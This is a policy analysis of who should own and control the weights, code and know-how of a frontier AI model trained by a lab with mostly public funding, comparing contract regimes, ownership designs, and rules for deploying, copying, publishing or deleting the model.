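Neither country's experience is strong evidence about a frontier lab. Imanol Schlag, one of Apertus's leaders, said in CSCS's announcement that the model "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The Korean companies needed computing power and data that the state could offer. A lab that already leads the market would benefit less from public support and would lose more by publishing its weights.

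### One successor under four sets of rules

Suppose a lab has a base model, training code and data that it funded itself. A public project hires the lab to train a successor from scratch. The training costs $5 billion, less than the $6.6 billion that the *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* projects for a leading training run in 2028. The project pays $4 billion, or 80%, and the lab pays the rest. The lab's engineers and AI systems write new training code, and the base model generates some of the training data. Nobody copies the base weights into the successor.

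The table assumes that weights count as software, the lab does not sell the base model as commercial software, and the two sides split the cost of every new item 80/20. The GSA-style split column follows the drafts of that clause, although GSA wrote it for buying AI products.

| Asset | Defence rules | Civilian rules | GSA-style split | ITER-style agreement | Who has the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
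| Base weights and existing code | Lab owns; restricted rights if delivered | Lab owns and may withhold them, unless the contract lets the agency order them | Lab owns; the government's licence ends with the contract | Lab owns; the project may use secret background free, but only to build, run and repair its system | Lab |
| Existing training data | Lab keeps its rights; perhaps no standard licence | Lab may withhold its own confidential data, with the same exception | Lab keeps its rights | As above, if the lab's own suppliers allow it | Lab |
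| Successor weights | Lab owns; government purpose rights, then unlimited rights five years after signing | Lab owns; unlimited rights at once | Government owns; lab may use them only for the contract | Lab owns; members get free research use and can buy a commercial licence, both within an agreed field | Lab, until it delivers a copy |
| New training code | As for the successor weights | As for the successor weights | Government probably owns it | As for the successor weights | Lab, until it delivers a copy |
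| Unwritten know-how | No licence | No licence | No transfer, though the drafts might restrict reuse | No licence | Lab's staff |

Under a defence contract, the lab's $1 billion buys five years in which the government cannot let competitors sell the successor model. Under a civilian contract, it buys nothing unless the agency accepts narrower rights. Under a GSA-style split, the lab would help pay for a model it could not sell.

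The defence rules also give each side a reason to argue about which costs the lab pays. If the lab spent its $1 billion on separate software tools and the government paid for the whole training run, the government could claim unlimited rights in the weights immediately. The lab would therefore want to pay for part of the run, while the agency would do better to pay for all of it and let the lab pay for the tools.

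An ITER-style agreement would suit the lab well. The members would have to limit their licence to a purpose, such as public services or scientific research, and pay the lab for other uses of a model they had mostly funded.

#### Code that AI systems write

If an AI system wrote most of the new training code with little human direction, the code may have no US copyright, a problem that none of the four sets of rules addresses. The government would still get its data rights, which do not depend on who wrote the code. But the lab's title might amount to only a trade secret, which the lab would lose if officials used their unlimited rights to publish the code.

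A project that took title would have the same difficulty, because an assignment of AI-written code might give it few rights it could enforce against third parties. Getting the files and keeping them confidential should therefore matter more to the project than title.

Cost records would also need to change. Engineers can charge their hours to a contract, but an AI system may work on both the successor and the lab's commercial products on the same day. The lab would have to record which project paid for the computing time behind each piece of code. It would also have to check new files for its existing private code, since a system that has learned from that code may reproduce parts of it.

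### Five ways to divide ownership

The two sides do not have to use any of these rules as they stand. The simplest alternative is for the lab to own everything and give the project a broad, permanent licence. The lab would have good reason to use its best methods, because it could sell the result. With a copy of the files, the project could use the successor for any public purpose and hire another company to maintain it. But the lab would own a model that the public had mostly paid for, and could sell it to customers the members distrusted unless the contract or export law prevented it.

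The project could instead own the successor and license it back to the lab, which might be free to sell it in member countries. The project would then keep control even if another company bought the lab or the lab changed its usage policy. Forethought's plan is close to this design. Ownership would be of little use, though, if the project's staff could not run or improve the model. And if the licence were generous enough to attract a leading lab, it might give the lab nearly everything a private owner would want.

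Under a third design, the lab owns the base model and the project owns whatever derives from it. Both sides can see why this is fair, and it works well for an adapter. The successor is harder to classify because it contains none of the base weights. It might not count as a "derivative", in which case the contract would have no rule for it. If the contract instead covered everything the base model had helped to make, the project might claim the lab's next commercial model as well. It would be safer to define the project's share as "all weights trained under this contract". The project would also need a licence to the lab's existing code, because without one it could own the successor but be unable to retrain it.

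Joint ownership is appealing when the government and the lab have both paid, because neither could sell the whole model or shut the other out. But an 80% share would not give an owner 80% of the control. Under US law, each co-owner of a patent may use and license it without asking or paying the others, unless they agree otherwise. In Britain, a co-owner needs the others' consent to license a patent. Either owner can destroy a trade secret by disclosing it. The parties would therefore need to agree on a rule for every important decision, and joint ownership would add little to those rules.

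The last option is to publish the weights. Every taxpayer could have a copy, no company could lock the project in, and a country that left could keep using the model. But nobody can recall a published model, and the lab would be giving its competitors a product that cost it $1 billion. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers decide how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks in context. CFG's three stages follow a similar idea. Under either approach, someone has to own the model and keep it secure until the decision to publish, so the contract still needs one of the other four designs.

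### Problems particular to frontier AI

#### A licence to disclose

Unlimited rights let officials give software to anyone. Releasing a program for planning supply routes would mainly hurt the firm that wrote it, but the same right would let an agency spread a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The agency would have no duty to publish the model, and secrecy or export rules might prevent it from doing so, but the standard licence contains no safety test. Leaving title with the lab does not solve this, because the lab could publish the model too. The contract should treat disclosure as a separate decision, regardless of who holds title or how broad the licence to use the model is.

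#### Five years is a long time for a model

Suppose the parties sign a defence contract in January 2027 and the lab finishes the successor in December 2028. The government would get unlimited rights in January 2032, when the model would be three years old and the lab would probably have replaced it several times. The five-year period would therefore protect the lab for most of the model's commercial life, and the public would get full rights only after the model was obsolete.

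A model might remain dangerous after it loses its commercial value. A model that could help someone develop a weapon in 2028 could still do so in 2032, although publishing it would do less additional harm if similar models were already freely available. The parties could, for example, end the lab's commercial protection a year after the model's first release but make disclosure depend on safety tests instead of a set date.

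#### Too much power in one place

Exclusive public ownership could give one government sole control of the world's most capable model. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power as disadvantages of an international project compared with regulated private development. Its remedies include spreading votes among several democracies and designing the model not to be loyal to any one country or person. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects public control altogether.

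Private title can also concentrate power, but a company normally has competitors, and a government can regulate it. The risk from public title is greatest if the project also bans everyone else from training similar models, as Forethought and Hausenloy et al. both propose. Without such a ban, public title would be much less dangerous because other labs would still offer alternatives.

#### Labs that hold back their best technology

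A lab that dislikes the terms can refuse the contract. South Korea had a similar problem when it planned a national AI computing centre with 51% public ownership. Kim reports that two tenders failed to produce a viable bidder. The government then cut the public share to below 30% and relaxed other conditions, and a group led by Samsung SDS signed in May 2026. The case concerned shares in a data centre rather than IP, and private investors also objected to carrying most of the financial risk, but it suggests that companies are reluctant to fund a project that the state controls.

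A lab might also accept the contract but use its second-best methods. The project would find this hard to detect, because it could not see what the lab had kept back. The project could require the successor to match the lab's own commercial models on agreed tests, and withhold some of the payment if it fell short. It could also settle for a licence to use secret background only in the project, as under the ITER treaty, which would threaten the lab's business far less than a licence to share it.

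Patent rights are easier to obtain. In April 2026 a group whose founding board members include Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Microsoft began licensing patents on foundation models (large general-purpose models), according to the Shared AI License Foundation (2026). The news service MLex reports that the arrangement would probably cover about 41% of Anthropic's patents. The arrangement does not include the weights, code or trade secrets that a project would need most.

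A lab may give up more rights in return for money and computing power. Forethought suggests paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, partly to make them want the work. South Korea lets the cloud companies that run its publicly financed AI chips keep some for their own business, including 2,680 of the 13,136 in its 2025 programme. A project could also offer a lab computing time in exchange for title to the successor model.

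#### Lessons that engineers take with them

Most of the engineers who train the successor will later build the lab's commercial models, and no ownership arrangement stops them from using what they learned. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a ban on similar work, but it would make the best engineers hard to recruit, and California, where many frontier labs are based, generally does not enforce such bans on employees. A ban on joining other employers would also not affect engineers who stay at the lab.

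The project could keep its engineers separate from the commercial teams, but it would then lose much of the lab's experience. The project may do better to accept that lessons will spread to those teams and bargain for something in return, such as a lower price or a licence to the improvements the lab makes over the next two years. It would still make sense to restrict the sharing of dangerous methods.

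#### Which design fits the example?

For the $5 billion successor, the project should probably own the weights and license them back to the lab, if the project has the staff and computers to use them. The public pays most of the cost, and the lab can still earn money from the model. The lab should keep its base model, its existing code and any general tools it writes, and license them to the project. A project without the staff would do better to let the lab own the weights, and to use its own bargaining power to obtain a copy and a veto over dangerous uses. The first arrangement assumes that the lab would accept the project's ownership of the weights, which nobody has tested.

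### Who may deploy, copy, change or delete the weights?

An owner can normally do all of these things, but a contract can give each power to someone else. LG's licence for K-EXAONE, for example, lets a company run the model commercially without leaving it free to supply copies to others.

Shares in the lab are a poor substitute for such terms. In June 2026 President Trump said the US government might take stakes in AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Shareholders do not own a company's assets, so a stake would not by itself entitle the government to a copy of the weights.

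In the example, the parties might divide the powers like this, whichever of them has title:

| Power | Who could hold it | How the contract could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the model for a new use | The lab proposes; the project's board approves after safety tests | The servers accept only approved versions |
| Copy the weights to another site | The project's head of security, from an agreed list of sites | Encryption, and a record of every copy |
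| Change the model | Either side, for its own permitted uses | The changed model counts as new and has to pass the tests again |
| Publish the weights or transfer them to an outsider | Member states by a two-thirds vote, with the lab's consent while it still sells the model | No single party can decrypt the stored file |
| Suspend the model | The lab or the board, each acting alone | The suspension ends after 14 days unless the board confirms it |
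| Delete the model | The lab and the board together | Independent witnesses, and a sealed copy if investigators may need one |

The board would need people who understand the decisions. CFG proposes that independent experts advise on model releases and that representatives of the member countries approve the most important ones. The institution's managers would still make daily decisions, which is sensible because a board of politicians could not review every minor update.

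Technical controls can make some of these rules harder to break. Forethought proposes to encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the nine founding countries, so that nobody could decrypt them unless at least six agreed. If feasible, this would protect the stored weights well. But chips normally need decrypted weights in memory to run a model, so once six countries had approved a deployment, the data centre's operator might be able to copy the weights unless secure hardware prevented it. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so the other members would have to trust either that hardware or the Americans.

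The founding countries would also have access to "kill switches" in the data centres. A switch can stop the servers, but it has no effect on a copy that someone has already taken elsewhere. If one country could use a switch alone, it could cut off the others during an unrelated dispute.

Contractual promises work best for reversible decisions. If the lab deploys the successor for a forbidden purpose, a court can order it to stop and pay damages, but a court cannot undo publication or the deletion of the only copy. The project should therefore rely on technical controls for publication and deletion, and can leave more of the ordinary deployment decisions to the contract.

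The contract should also require anyone who acquires the weights to accept the same limits. Otherwise, a company that bought the lab's assets could obtain the successor without being bound by the lab's promises about it.
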